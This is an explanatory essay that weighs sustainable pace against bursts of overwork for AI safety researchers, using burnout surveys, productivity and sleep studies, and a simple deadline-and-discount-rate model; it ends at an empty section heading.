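# When unsustainable effort is justified in long-horizon AI safety research

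## What sustainable and unsustainable effort mean in AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some researchers test new models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. Others work on alignment, looking for ways to train models to reliably do what their developers intend, or on rules for companies and governments. Much of this work is meant to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two of them can give different dates for its arrival without disagreeing about much.

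Suppose an AI safety researcher can work either 40 hours a week for ten years or 60 hours a week for about two years, after which she will probably be worn out and leave the field for good. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for something close to the second option in a comment on Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), an essay on how to live if one thinks AI risk is urgent. He thought some people are worth hiring if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. For them, the best bet might be to try working 60 hours and give up alignment work permanently if it proved too much. He was very unconfident about this.

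A researcher who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, works 20,000 hours in ten years. One who works 60 hours a week and burns out after two years works 6,000 hours, compared with her colleague's 4,000 over the same two years. Which comparison matters depends on the deadline, the time after which a given piece of safety work can no longer change the outcome. If the deadline is two years away, the researcher who burned out did 50% more work before it than her colleague. If it is ten years away, she did less than a third as much. Deadlines differ from one piece of work to the next. A training method has to be ready before developers train the model that needs it, which may be well before AGI arrives, while a plan for handling an accident stays useful until the accident.

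Sustainable and unsustainable effort differ both in hours and in the condition in which they leave the researcher. Capacity is the health, skill, judgement, trust, staff and money that a person, organisation or field draws on to do later work. Effort is unsustainable when it uses up capacity faster than rest, training or recruitment restores it, so that the effort must end or output must fall. Salamon calls this borrowing from the future and gives examples such as skipping sleep, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends. Losing a night's sleep can make sense for someone with five hours to finish a task, but it makes much less sense for someone with a year.

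A steady pace is the highest level of effort a person, organisation or field can keep up without running down capacity. A burst is a period of unsustainable effort, whether or not anyone planned its end. The two years at 60 hours are a burst even if the researcher believed at the start that she could carry on indefinitely.

A burst can leave her burned out. Burnout here means lasting exhaustion and loss of engagement that come from work and that lower a person's output or end a career in the field. Tiredness that goes away after two weeks' holiday does not count. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* gives a similar definition, which attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress and lists exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

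The researcher could do the calculation if she knew her deadline, but she doesn't, partly because nobody knows when AGI will come. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level, such as AGI. It works best as a probability distribution, since a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future), Toby Ord put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In 2022, Salamon wrote that she would not be too surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty. Forecasters still differ by decades.

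Nobody knows how much work safety needs, either, because nobody has a reliable account of which work would solve the problem. Salamon calls such an account an accurate map and thinks the field lacks one. How long the work takes also depends on its serial depth, the number of research steps that must be done one after another. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to stand before work on the next can begin. If safety needed ten such steps of a year each, a thousand people working overtime might shorten each step somewhat but would still not finish in two years. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor in his essay, and he could not say how many years ahead it requires people to start.

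### A person, an organisation and a field

Effort can be unsustainable for one person, an organisation or the whole field, and each runs short of different things.

Unsustainable effort leaves a person short of health and of hours in which she can think. Hieu Pham, who had earlier worked at xAI, left OpenAI in February 2026 after a little over seven months. According to Hindustan Times' *'I am burnt out'* (2026), he wrote that the mental deterioration he used to scoff at was real and dangerous, and that he would take a break from frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Pham described his work as building such systems, so he is not an example of a safety researcher leaving the field. But the effect on an employer or a field is the same in both cases, because the work the person would have done there in the following years is lost or at least delayed.

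In a survey of people who work on large-scale risks, 59% of respondents reported some experience of burnout and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed the results with host Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast episode recorded in June 2026 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Some of them worked on animal welfare, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to take part. Greenberg also noted that people use "burnout" to mean different things, from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many safety researchers have burnt out in the strict sense above.

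An organisation can run down its staff and management while most of its employees stay well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, independently tests advanced models, often before their release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of its employees had gone on sick leave with stress. Kommersant's *AI company employees complain of stress from psychological pressure* (2026), which relays that report in Russian, lists tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fear of what the models can do among the causes. Four more people told the Financial Times that the schedules were affecting staff, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the report. These accounts are anonymous and do not separate the strain of the schedules from the strain of the subject. Whatever the cause, the institute can test less when experienced testers are away because, as Kommersant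 notes, people have to catch the dangerous behaviour that automatic tests miss.

Management deteriorates less visibly. Salamon has heard people defend leaving poor working conditions in place, to save the manager's time, on the ground that AI risk is an emergency. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), a participant in the Generator Residency, a programme for newcomers to the field, reports that several residents found the senior people they worked with sharp in emergencies but much less reliable about ordinary follow-through. These are impressions from one summer of one programme. But a junior researcher who spends a week unsure what her manager wants loses that week, even though her hours worked look the same.

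A field depends on money, the trust of outsiders and a supply of newcomers. Trust is the easiest of these to lose without noticing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write papers puts off safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Each of them may be right that the time is better used elsewhere. But if enough of them skip the write-up, other scientists have less to check and less reason to believe the results, and safety researchers may need that belief later when they ask a company or a government to act on a finding. Fast growth can also harm a field. Ord counts movement building among the most valuable early work, but he warns that a movement that grows as fast as it can may change its core values or become more likely to collapse.

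A field can sustain a pace of work that its individual researchers cannot. Suppose five people hold a research post in turn, each working 60 hours a week for two years and then quitting. Over ten years, the post yields 30,000 hours of work, compared with 20,000 from one person working 40 hours a week. The field gets those extra hours only as long as it can replace each person who quits.

The advantage shrinks once newcomers need time to learn the job. If each researcher does no useful work for the first six months, the five together give 22,500 useful hours and the single steady researcher gives 19,000. If learning takes a full year, the five give 15,000 and the steady researcher gives 18,000. The totals are equal when learning takes about nine months. This calculation still overstates the case for the relay, because it values a researcher's ninth year no more than her second and assumes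 that the recruits were not already doing useful safety work elsewhere. It also leaves out what the five people lose, which is a moral objection to the relay even when it produces more useful hours.

A field's effort can also be unsustainable even when its members all work 40 hours a week and sleep well, for example if it spends three years' funding in one year.

### Long hours that last

Long hours can be sustainable. If a researcher can work 60 hours a week for years and stay healthy, curious and good at her job, then 60 hours is within her steady pace. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares his work with his time in competitive sport. He writes that training 20 hours a week on top of full-time study can feel easy to someone who loves it. He thinks the same is true of some of OpenAI's core staff, even on schedules such as "996" (9am to 9pm, six days a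 week). He also warns that without rest mental performance can decline sooner than physical performance, and that overwork pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches. A researcher might therefore keep working long hours for some time after she has stopped having her best ideas.

Effort can be unsustainable even without long hours. A senior programme manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suspects that burnout in the field is high even among people who do not work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the work. One resident in the same account arrived well connected and fairly sure of moving into AI safety, burnt out quickly, and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout, as conversations at lunch, at home and at parties were also about AI safety.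 For someone in that position, cutting hours from 50 to 40 a week might do little, because they would still be thinking and talking about the work in their time off.

Hardly anyone could keep up the most intense pushes. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). Such a push is a burst by almost any standard, but it need not end in burnout. If the team then rests until its capacity is back, the push has used up some weeks for recovery. If the next push starts before then, the remaining fatigue carries over into it.

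So capacity is the thing to watch, and hours worked are only a rough guide to it. Salamon suggests asking whether a person keeps a home that is good for her, exercises, and studies things that help her understand the world, or whether she lives on stimulants, says she has no time for textbooks, and lacks the energy to take an interest in anything new. These signs are impressionistic and tend to appear after the damage has begun. Eli Tyre's *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) distinguishes the least rest that keeps someone functional from the larger amount that lets her get the most done. A researcher who takes only the minimum may get less done while believing she is making a sacrifice for safety.

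### What a decision about a burst has to settle

Three questions have to be answered in order: what a burst of unsustainable effort gains and loses, when the gains exceed the losses, and how anyone could recognise that moment in time to act on it.

The benefit of unsustainable effort is the extra useful work done before the deadline. If tired people do worse work, this is less than the extra hours would normally produce. The benefit has to be weighed against the later work that can't be done because capacity was lost, at whichever of the three levels that happens.

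Comparing sustainable and unsustainable effort requires a discount rate on labour, the yearly rate at which an hour of safety work loses value because it comes later. At 50% a year, an hour of work two years from now is worth a quarter of an hour today. At 5%, it is worth about nine tenths. Shlegeris's case for the 60-hour week relied on a high rate, which he thought plausible if many more people will want to work on alignment in future, making each person's hour count for less. For some work the rate may be negative, because researchers who wait will know better which problems matter. Two years of extreme effort are also worth little if nobody can say what to spend them on, or if the work can only be done one step at a time.

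Recognising crunch time is a separate problem. For a burst of effort, the relevant crunch time is the last months or years before a deadline, when AI can already speed up research but people can still steer the result. The phrase has also been used more broadly, which matters to anyone who takes it as a call to work harder. Tyre uses "final crunch time" for a period of a few months to a few years because others had used "crunch time" for the whole century. *Slowing AI*, a short post on what extra time before dangerous AI would be good for, places crunch time shortly before developers deploy critical models.

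In AI safety, a fire alarm is a signal from which researchers could reliably learn that AGI is near. They could work at a steady pace until the signal came, then increase their effort. Without such a signal, they have to decide on weaker evidence when to start a burst of unsustainable work. If they start a two-year burst five years before AGI arrives, the field will be without them for the last three years.

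## How extra hours turn into output and exhaustion

A researcher who goes from 40 to 60 hours a week works 50% more hours, but her output rises by 50% only if the added hours are as productive as the old ones. Economists write effective labour as L = E × H, where H is hours worked and E is effort per hour. If fatigue lowers E in a straight line, so that E = a − bH, then L = aH − bH². Output then rises more and more slowly until it peaks at a/(2b) hours, when she works at half the rate she would manage fresh. Total output can therefore keep rising long after a person has noticeably slowed down, so feeling tired doesn't prove that the extra hours are useless.

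### Output in long working weeks

Some of the most detailed figures on very long weeks come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue and hours. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reexamined the hours and output figures that the committee's investigators had copied from the factories' wage sheets, most of them from 1916. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories had counted their output to pay them, and the workers didn't know that anyone would study them.

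Pencavel's main data are 122 weekly averages for about 210 women, men and teenage boys who machined munitions parts. Their weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Up to 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The table shows total output calculated from his coefficients, with a 40-hour week set at 100.

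| Hours a week | Output |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100 |
| 49 | 122 |
| 55 | 133 |
| 60 | 138 |
| 63 | 139 |
| 70 | 134 |

In Pencavel's data, going from 40 to 60 hours a week raised output by about 38%. More than half of that gain came from the first nine extra hours, and the sixtieth hour added only about a fifth as much as the fortieth. A 60-hour week still produced about 11% more than a 50-hour week, although people often cite this research for the claim that output falls after 50 hours. Only the output added by each extra hour falls at that point. Pencavel had few observations above 63 hours, so the decline at the top of the range is less certain than the flattening before it.

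The number of days mattered as well as the number of hours. People produced about 10% less in weeks that included Sunday work than in other weeks with the same total hours. On those estimates, 60 hours over six days yielded roughly 45% more than a 40-hour week, but 60 hours over seven days yielded only about 30% more. The coefficients Pencavel reports imply that 70 hours over seven days produced about a tenth more than 48 hours over six, a small gain for 22 extra hours. He writes that the 48-hour week produced slightly more, but his coefficients don't support this.

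These figures may understate fatigue. People who had fallen ill from long hours were absent, so the estimates describe those who could tolerate the work. Pencavel also suspects that workers suppressed some fatigue because the country was at war. Safety researchers who believe that a catastrophe is close might do the same.

The curve does not hold for everyone. Pencavel also looked at 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some weighing about 140 pounds (64 kg). Their output rose in a straight line with their hours, which ranged from 25 to 63. More than half worked 45 hours or less, so few could have shown a slowdown, but those who worked longest did not produce visibly less per hour. He concludes that the threshold depends on the work and the worker.

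Few employers noticed any of this, even though they could count the shells their workers made. In January 1916 the committee recommended cutting hours to at most 60 a week for women and about 65 to 67 for men, arguing that total output would not suffer. In its final report it called even those hours too long. The economist John Hicks, whom Pencavel quotes, thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could cut hours and keep output the same. The manager of a research team has no such count of output, so she is even less likely to notice when extra hours stop adding to it.

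Fatigue also appears in much shorter weeks. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) followed 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre over 33,123 working days, from 2008 to the start of 2010. A planning department set the schedules from forecasts of customer demand, so Collewet and Sauermann could compare the same agent on longer and shorter days that she had mostly not chosen. Comparing people who choose long hours with people who choose short ones would have mixed up the effect of hours with differences in ability or motivation.

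When an agent worked 1% more hours in a day, she answered about 0.9% more calls. The slowdown was mild, but these were mostly part-time workers who spent an average of 4.6 hours a day on calls. Agents in their first year slowed down much more than experienced ones. Perhaps experience makes the work less tiring, or perhaps the people who tire easily leave. If the second explanation is right, the senior people in a demanding field are a poor guide to how newcomers will cope with the same hours.

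The result depends on which hours one counts. Collewet and Sauermann found the slowdown when they counted only time spent handling calls. When they counted all of an agent's time at the workplace, including breaks and training, the slowdown disappeared and output looked proportional to hours. A researcher who reports a 60-hour week may be counting lunch and conversations, and some of that time is rest. Her week is then less tiring than 60 hours at a lathe, but she also does less than 60 hours of work.

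Other studies disagree about whether an extra hour of work adds nearly a full hour's output or much less. In their review of earlier work, Collewet and Sauermann report that citrus pickers harvested in proportion to their hours, while paramedics on long shifts showed diminishing returns. Studies that compare whole firms tend to find output roughly proportional to hours. Most studies of industries find diminishing returns, but their measures of hours and output are cruder. No study in this literature finds that a moderate increase from 40 hours adds nothing. At 60 hours, the munitions records are the more relevant evidence, though they are old.

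### What long hours use up

The munitions figures relate a week's output to the same week's hours, so they overstate the gain from long hours if those hours reduce what people can do afterwards. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, tested for this by also relating munition workers' output to their hours in adjacent weeks. He found that a long week left them too little time to recover and that their later work suffered. Collewet and Sauermann found no such effect in the call centre, where the hours agents had worked on previous days made no difference to their speed. But these agents handled calls for an average of only 17.7 hours a week and had plenty of time to rest. Together, the results fit the idea that fatigue carries over when people have too little time to recover between shifts.

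A week has 168 hours, and sleeping eight hours a night takes 56 of them. A 60-hour working week leaves 52 waking hours for everything else, or more than seven a day. A 90-hour week leaves a person 22, about three a day, for meals, travel, washing and time with anyone she lives with. A 100-hour week leaves less than two a day. Someone working 60 hours can sleep normally if she gives up other things, but at 90 or 100 hours she will almost certainly sleep less.

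People who sleep too little are bad at noticing the damage it does. In one laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Participants in a companion experiment went three nights without sleep, and the two experiments had 48 participants in total. Those who spent four or six hours in bed got steadily worse at every cognitive task, and by the end even the six-hour group's deficits were comparable to those that follow a night or more without sleep. They felt sleepier at first, but their sleepiness ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept falling.

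Lapses of attention rose almost linearly with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who stays awake for 18 hours a day builds up about 30 such excess hours in two weeks. The experiment was small and done in a laboratory, with tasks much simpler than research. But its results are a serious problem for any plan under which a researcher works extreme hours until she notices her work getting worse, because she may not notice.

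People differ in how badly lost sleep affects them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that these differences are stable, much like a trait. This supports Shlegeris's view that unusual hours suit some people and not others. It also means that copying a colleague who seems fine on five hours' sleep is risky, because she may be unusually resistant or may not have noticed her own decline.

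Recovery from a few short nights can be quick, though it is uneven. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* reports that young adults' sleep structure, such as the time they spent in each stage, recovered fully within one or two nights of eight hours in bed. Adolescents' sleep structure did not fully recover over a weekend, and the effects carried over into the following week. Sleep structure may also return to normal before performance does. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, a review, describes an experiment in which people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights and then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the faster they worked through mental tasks. Sustained attention, sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern. A researcher who sleeps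 in on Saturday might therefore work quickly again on Sunday but still miss things.

The physical risks build up more slowly. The World Health Organization estimates that people who work 55 hours a week or more have about a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease. These are relative risks, and both outcomes are rare among people in their twenties and thirties, who do much of the work in AI safety. The added risk matters for someone who plans to work this way for decades. Over a two-year burst, the field is likely to lose far less work to stroke and heart disease than to exhaustion, though lost work doesn't measure the harm to a person who has a stroke.

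Mistakes are a more immediate problem. Pencavel's 2014 paper cites an analysis of more than ten thousand American workers, which found that those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate than others, after adjusting for several other differences. It also cites a study of hospital nurses, who were significantly more likely to make errors when they worked more than 12 hours in a shift or 40 in a week. People who work long hours may differ from their colleagues in ways these studies missed, so the hours may not explain the whole difference. But nursing is more like research than shell-making is, in that a nurse's error can go unnoticed at first and cause harm later.

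### How far this carries over to research

None of these people were doing research. A munition worker who makes 38% more fuze parts has produced 38% more of what the army needs, but a safety researcher who runs 38% more experiments may have learnt nothing more if they were the wrong experiments. The factory figures apply best to safety work made up of many similar pieces, such as putting a new model through a fixed set of tests before release, and worst to work where one good idea can make months of effort unnecessary.

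In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that as he burns out while helping to build Olmo, a family of open language models, his writing gets worse and so does his ability to spot technical dead ends. These declines would not show up in a count of experiments. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, the loss can easily be larger than the gain from extra hours. At the munition workers' rate, a researcher working 60 hours a week gains the equivalent of about 15 ordinary hours. If fatigue makes her pursue one dead end for the equivalent of 80 ordinary hours, she loses more than five weeks of those gains.

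The call-centre results are some evidence that longer days need not reduce quality. When agents worked longer days, their customers were slightly less likely to ring back within a week, and the agents resolved slightly more problems without making a further call. Collewet and Sauermann suggest that agents may have learnt about the day's common faults or taken more care as they slowed down. A researcher who spends a long day on one confusing result may benefit in a similar way. But the agents' days were far shorter than hers, so we can't infer that she would also be more careful in her eleventh hour.

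A better argument for long hours in research is that some tasks take the same amount of time however long the week is. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week on meetings, email and new papers. A 40-hour week leaves her 30 hours for research, and a 60-hour week leaves her 50, which is 67% more. Even if fatigue makes each of the added 20 hours worth only 60% of a normal hour, her research output rises by 40%. Lambert's description of his work makes this kind of fixed overhead plausible. He writes that training a model now involves many more stages than it did around the launch of ChatGPT, and that people have to keep ever more technical context in their heads. But he adds that this crowds out hobbies and peace of mind, so keeping up with that context may also leave the researcher less rested.

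Lambert writes that much of the effort to catch up with leading models is extended grinding to stabilise and replicate something known to work. Longer hours help with this kind of work, which in safety research includes reproducing a published result on a newer model or cleaning a dataset. But when nobody knows how to solve a problem, a researcher spends much of her time deciding what to try, and Lambert's warning about narrow and uncreative thinking applies directly.

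The companies that build the most capable AI systems look like a counterexample, because some of their staff work extreme hours and their models improve quickly. In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article reprinted in Mint, that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. According to passages reposted in JL's *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results Rises* (2025), only a subset of workers kept this pace, namely those who improve core models or build new products from them. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, described weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm at AI startups.

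The hours were still long a year later. In August 2026, Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* reported that employees had told the BBC in interviews that AI had brought them longer hours and more pressure. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* also describes weekend shifts and crisis meetings.

These reports establish that some people work such hours, at least for a while, but they give little evidence of what the hours produce. The figures come from employees, many of them anonymous, and the reporters had no measure of output to compare them with. The companies also have enormous computing resources and can hire unusually able people, so their progress doesn't show that the ninetieth hour of a week adds anything. Even if long weeks were wasteful, the companies might not have noticed and cut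 hours. Munitions employers didn't notice, and in a study of consultants, managers could not tell those who really worked 80 hours a week from those who only pretended to.

Choice may affect how much harm long hours do. Lambert notes that top researchers repeatedly told the Wall Street Journal that they worked long hours by choice. By contrast, TechSpot reports that some Meta employees told the BBC the company had "drafted" them onto AI teams and that anyone who refused would have to quit. People who set their own hours can in principle cut them when their work deteriorates, but the sleep experiment suggests they may not notice in time. Lambert also writes that the best researchers feel they will fall behind if they stop.

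If a researcher can leave AI agents to write code and run experiments overnight, her own hours matter less for how much gets done and more for whether anyone catches the mistakes. TweakTown's report lists extra reviewing among the tasks that AI has added to people's work. Reviewing depends on sustained attention, which did not simply improve with a longer recovery night in the sleep research. An AI worker who commented on Lambert's essay described trying to manage six sessions of one coding agent and three of another in the hope of finishing ten tasks by lunchtime, and called the sense of progress false. A tired researcher running many agents could produce a lot of work while checking very little of it.

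The most useful number for deciding whether to attempt a burst would be the chance of burning out after a given number of months at 60 hours a week. The survey Greenberg discussed is too small and too loosely worded to provide it. Even a precise count of people who have burnt out wouldn't show whether long hours were the cause or whether the same people would have burnt out at 40 hours too.

### Assumptions for a 60-hour week

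For work that comes in similar pieces, a researcher who moves from 40 to 60 hours a week can reasonably expect to get 25% to 45% more done at first. The top of that range fits the results for munition workers who kept their day of rest. It also fits the call-centre result, where output rose 0.9% for each 1% of extra hours. Extrapolated to 60 hours, a much longer week than the agents worked, that gives a gain of about 44%. The bottom of the range is roughly what munition workers gained from 60 hours spread over seven days, reduced slightly because the figures leave out people who were ill. Someone who loses many hours to fixed overhead might gain more than 45% for a time.

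For work that depends mainly on ideas and on noticing errors, any estimate of how much extra hours add to output is a guess. A gain of zero to 25% seems defensible, though output could fall if the researcher sleeps too little. A single figure for all research would hide how much the gain depends on the task. A team that has to finish a known set of tests in a month can expect to get more done by working overtime, but a team that doesn't know why its method fails may make more progress if it stops for the day.

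How long the gain lasts is less clear. Pencavel compared weeks of different lengths but did not estimate what happens to output over months of unbroken 60-hour weeks. The average week in his data was 51 hours, though in one of his four groups, the women who turned fuze bodies, about a quarter of weeks exceeded 61 hours. He later found that long weeks reduce subsequent output, which is a reason to expect the gain to shrink. A planner might count on most of the gain for a few weeks if people keep their usual sleep and a weekly day off, and on steadily less after that. If people cut their time in bed to six hours a night, their attention will probably deteriorate within the first two weeks.

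Recovery time depends on the kind of exhaustion. A healthy young adult may need only a night or two to recover from a few short nights, though her attention could take longer to return. After a long working week, an ordinary weekend may not be enough. The studies of munition workers and of sleep did not follow anyone who had burnt out, so they can't be used to estimate how long recovery from burnout takes. Anyone planning a burst should therefore consider a range of absences, from a few months to a permanent departure from the field. Over a six-month burst, the difference between a 25% and a 45% gain is about five weeks of ordinary work, which is less than one person loses if she burns out and is away for two months.

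## How to calculate whether a burst pays

A small model shows how a researcher's deadline, extra output and risk of burning out combine. The numbers below are round and illustrative, not estimated from data on real researchers. At a steady pace, the researcher produces one unit of useful work a year. In a burst, she produces 1.3 units a year for two years and then leaves the field for good.

The 30% gain is reasonable for work made up of similar pieces, but optimistic for work that depends on ideas or for a burst as long as two years. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how fast funders should spend their money. A researcher needs a different calculation because she can't save this year's hours for later.

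### A deadline she knows

If the deadline is T years away, the steady pace produces T units. The burst produces 1.3 units a year until she leaves, for a total of at most 2.6, so it produces more than the steady pace only if the deadline is less than 2.6 years away.

The possible gain is small compared with the possible loss. At best, with a deadline exactly two years away, the burst adds 0.6 units, or about seven months of ordinary work. If the deadline is five years away, she loses 2.4 units, and if it is ten years away, she loses 7.4.

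Safety experts have disagreed about whether they have more or less than 2.6 years. Justen, Base and Li summarised a 2023 survey that asked whether the field should sprint because the next one to two years were an especially good time to have an effect, or pace itself. Of the 19 respondents, about eight favoured pacing because they expected their opportunities to stay as good for five to ten years, while four or five thought the next one or two years mattered most. The question was about the whole field's resources, not one person's hours. But a researcher who had taken the shorter answer as her own deadline and started a two-year burst in autumn 2023 would have left by autumn 2025.

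### A discount rate on her work

Most researchers don't know their deadline, though they may have a view on how fast their work is losing value. Suppose the value falls at a constant rate r, so that an hour's work t years from now is worth e^(−rt) hours today. Over a career with no fixed end, the steady pace is worth

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

and the burst is worth

1.3 × ∫₀² e^(−rt) dt = 1.3(1 − e^(−2r))/r.

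So the burst is better if 1.3(1 − e^(−2r)) exceeds 1. This requires e^(−2r) to be below about 0.23, so r must be above about 0.73 a year, which means that work would have to lose about 52% of its value every year. At that rate, the assumption of an endless career hardly matters, because everything after the tenth year adds less than a thousandth of the total.

A survey provides some evidence on what rate people in and around the field would use. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to think about their last good hire. They said how many years later two equally able people could have arrived instead and been worth as much. An r of 0.73 corresponds to an answer of about 11 months.

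The median answer from 24 people was two years. 80,000 Hours expresses this as a discount rate of 41% a year, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. In the formula above, this corresponds to an r of 0.35, which makes the burst worth 65% as much as the steady pace. Roughly a tenth of respondents answered 0.7 years or less, and at those rates the burst is worth at least 12% more than the steady pace.

These answers are weak evidence. The respondents worked on many causes besides AI and had little time to think. Some placed little value on a second person because their own organisation needed only one, which would have made them look more impatient than they were. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to put much weight on the figures.

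It is easier to judge r after splitting it up. One can write

r = h + c − k,

where h is the rate at which the deadline may arrive, c is the rate at which an hour loses value because more people join the field, and k is the rate at which an hour gains value because people know better what to do with it.

The use of h as a discount rate comes from work on delayed rewards. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a known, constant risk of losing a future reward calls for exponential discounting, which the formula uses. If the risk is constant and nothing else affects the value of her work, an r of 0.73 means a median wait of ln 2/0.73, or about 0.95 years, until the deadline. The burst is then worthwhile only if she thinks the deadline is more likely than not to arrive within about 11 months.

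Shlegeris's case for a steep rate rested on c. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how much good people can do under different timelines, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If the value of an hour halves each time the field doubles in size, 25% growth gives a c of 0.22. For c alone to reach 0.73, the field would have to double every 11 months.

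AI safety may be growing faster than that community did. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That makes an hour of junior research less scarce, but the newcomers need supervision, which may make an hour of a supervisor's time more valuable. So c could be high for a new researcher and negative for her manager.

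*AI safety has 12 months left* gives another reason for a steep rate. Safety researchers have bargaining power over AI companies because they are hard to replace, and the essay suggests that AI could change that within 12 to 18 months. This is a stronger reason to use the bargaining power soon than to do two years' research at an unsustainable pace, because the essay also predicts that safety research will need people for longer than other work will.

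As for k, Ord argued that, other things being equal, labour is worth more the later it comes, because people can aim their efforts better when a threat is close. He made exceptions, such as work that changes a field's course, which does more good the earlier it happens. If k exceeds h + c, r is negative and a burst that ends in departure cannot do more good than the steady pace. With h = 0.15, c = 0.22 and k = 0.1, r is 0.27 and the burst is worth about 54% of the steady pace. All three values are guesses, but they would have to be fairly extreme for r to reach 0.73.

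### Why late deadlines matter so much

The burst is the better choice if a known deadline is less than 2.6 years away, but if the deadline has a constant yearly risk of arriving, the median wait must be less than 0.95 years. The second threshold is lower because the deadline might arrive late.

If the risk is constant and the median wait is 2.6 years, the steady pace produces 3.75 units on average, because some deadlines come much later than the median. The burst produces only 2.0. She has left by the two-year mark, when there is still a 59% chance that her work would be useful.

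The same test works for any forecast. Her gain is 0.3 times the number of useful years she expects within the next two years, and her loss is the number she expects after those two years. At a median wait of 0.95 years, each is about 0.31 units.

*Is there anything that's worth more* argues informally that the more uncertain the timeline is, the worse an idea it is to overstress. This holds in the model as long as the average wait stays the same. The steady total then doesn't change, because it depends only on the average wait. The burst loses output if the deadline comes in less than two years and gains nothing if it comes later, so a wider spread of possible dates can only lower its expected total.

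Even a researcher who is nearly sure that she has two years left should worry about being wrong. Suppose the only other possibility is that she has ten. The burst gains 0.6 units if she has two years and loses 7.4 if she has ten, so its expected value is negative once the chance of the later deadline exceeds 7.5%.

It is also a mistake to average the possible discount rates and put the average into the formula. Suppose h is equally likely to be 2, which means a median wait of about four months, or 0.1, which means about seven years. The steady pace then produces 5.25 units on average and the burst only 1.5, but the formula would favor the burst because the average rate, 1.05, is well above 0.73. If the deadline hasn't arrived after two years, when she has just left, she can be about 98% sure that the low rate was the true one. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted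 at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, similarly found that when nobody knows the right interest rate, the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible one.

Work may matter more if the deadline is near, because fewer people will have joined in by then. In what it calls a rough note, Forethought considers this plausible for people who can already work directly on preventing AI takeover. It also points out that resources and understanding have more time to grow on longer timelines. For work on making the future go better once that danger is past, it sees the greatest opportunities in timelines longer than ten years.

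The objection succeeds only if the difference is very large. If deadlines of two and ten years are equally likely, work before the two-year deadline must count more than 12 times as much as work before the ten-year one for the burst to be worthwhile. If it counts twice as much, the researcher must be about 86% sure of the two-year deadline.

### When burning out is only a risk

The calculation so far assumes that she always leaves after two years. Suppose instead that she has ten years of useful work ahead of her, and that after two years she either leaves, with probability p, or goes back to producing one unit a year. The burst gains 0.6 units for certain, but leaving would lose the eight units she would have produced in the remaining eight years. The burst is therefore worthwhile only if 8p is less than 0.6, or p is below 7.5%.

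For a deadline T years away, the highest acceptable risk is 0.6/(T − 2). The limit is 20% for a deadline 5 years away and about 2% for one 30 years away. It reaches 100% at 2.6 years, which agrees with the earlier result for someone certain to leave.

Burnout does less damage if the researcher later returns to work. If she is away for a year, the burst is worthwhile as long as her risk of burning out is below 60%. In general, the chance of burning out multiplied by the time lost has to stay under about seven months. Nobody has good figures for either number, so it is hard to be confident that a two-year burst meets this condition.

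### Three months and a slow recovery

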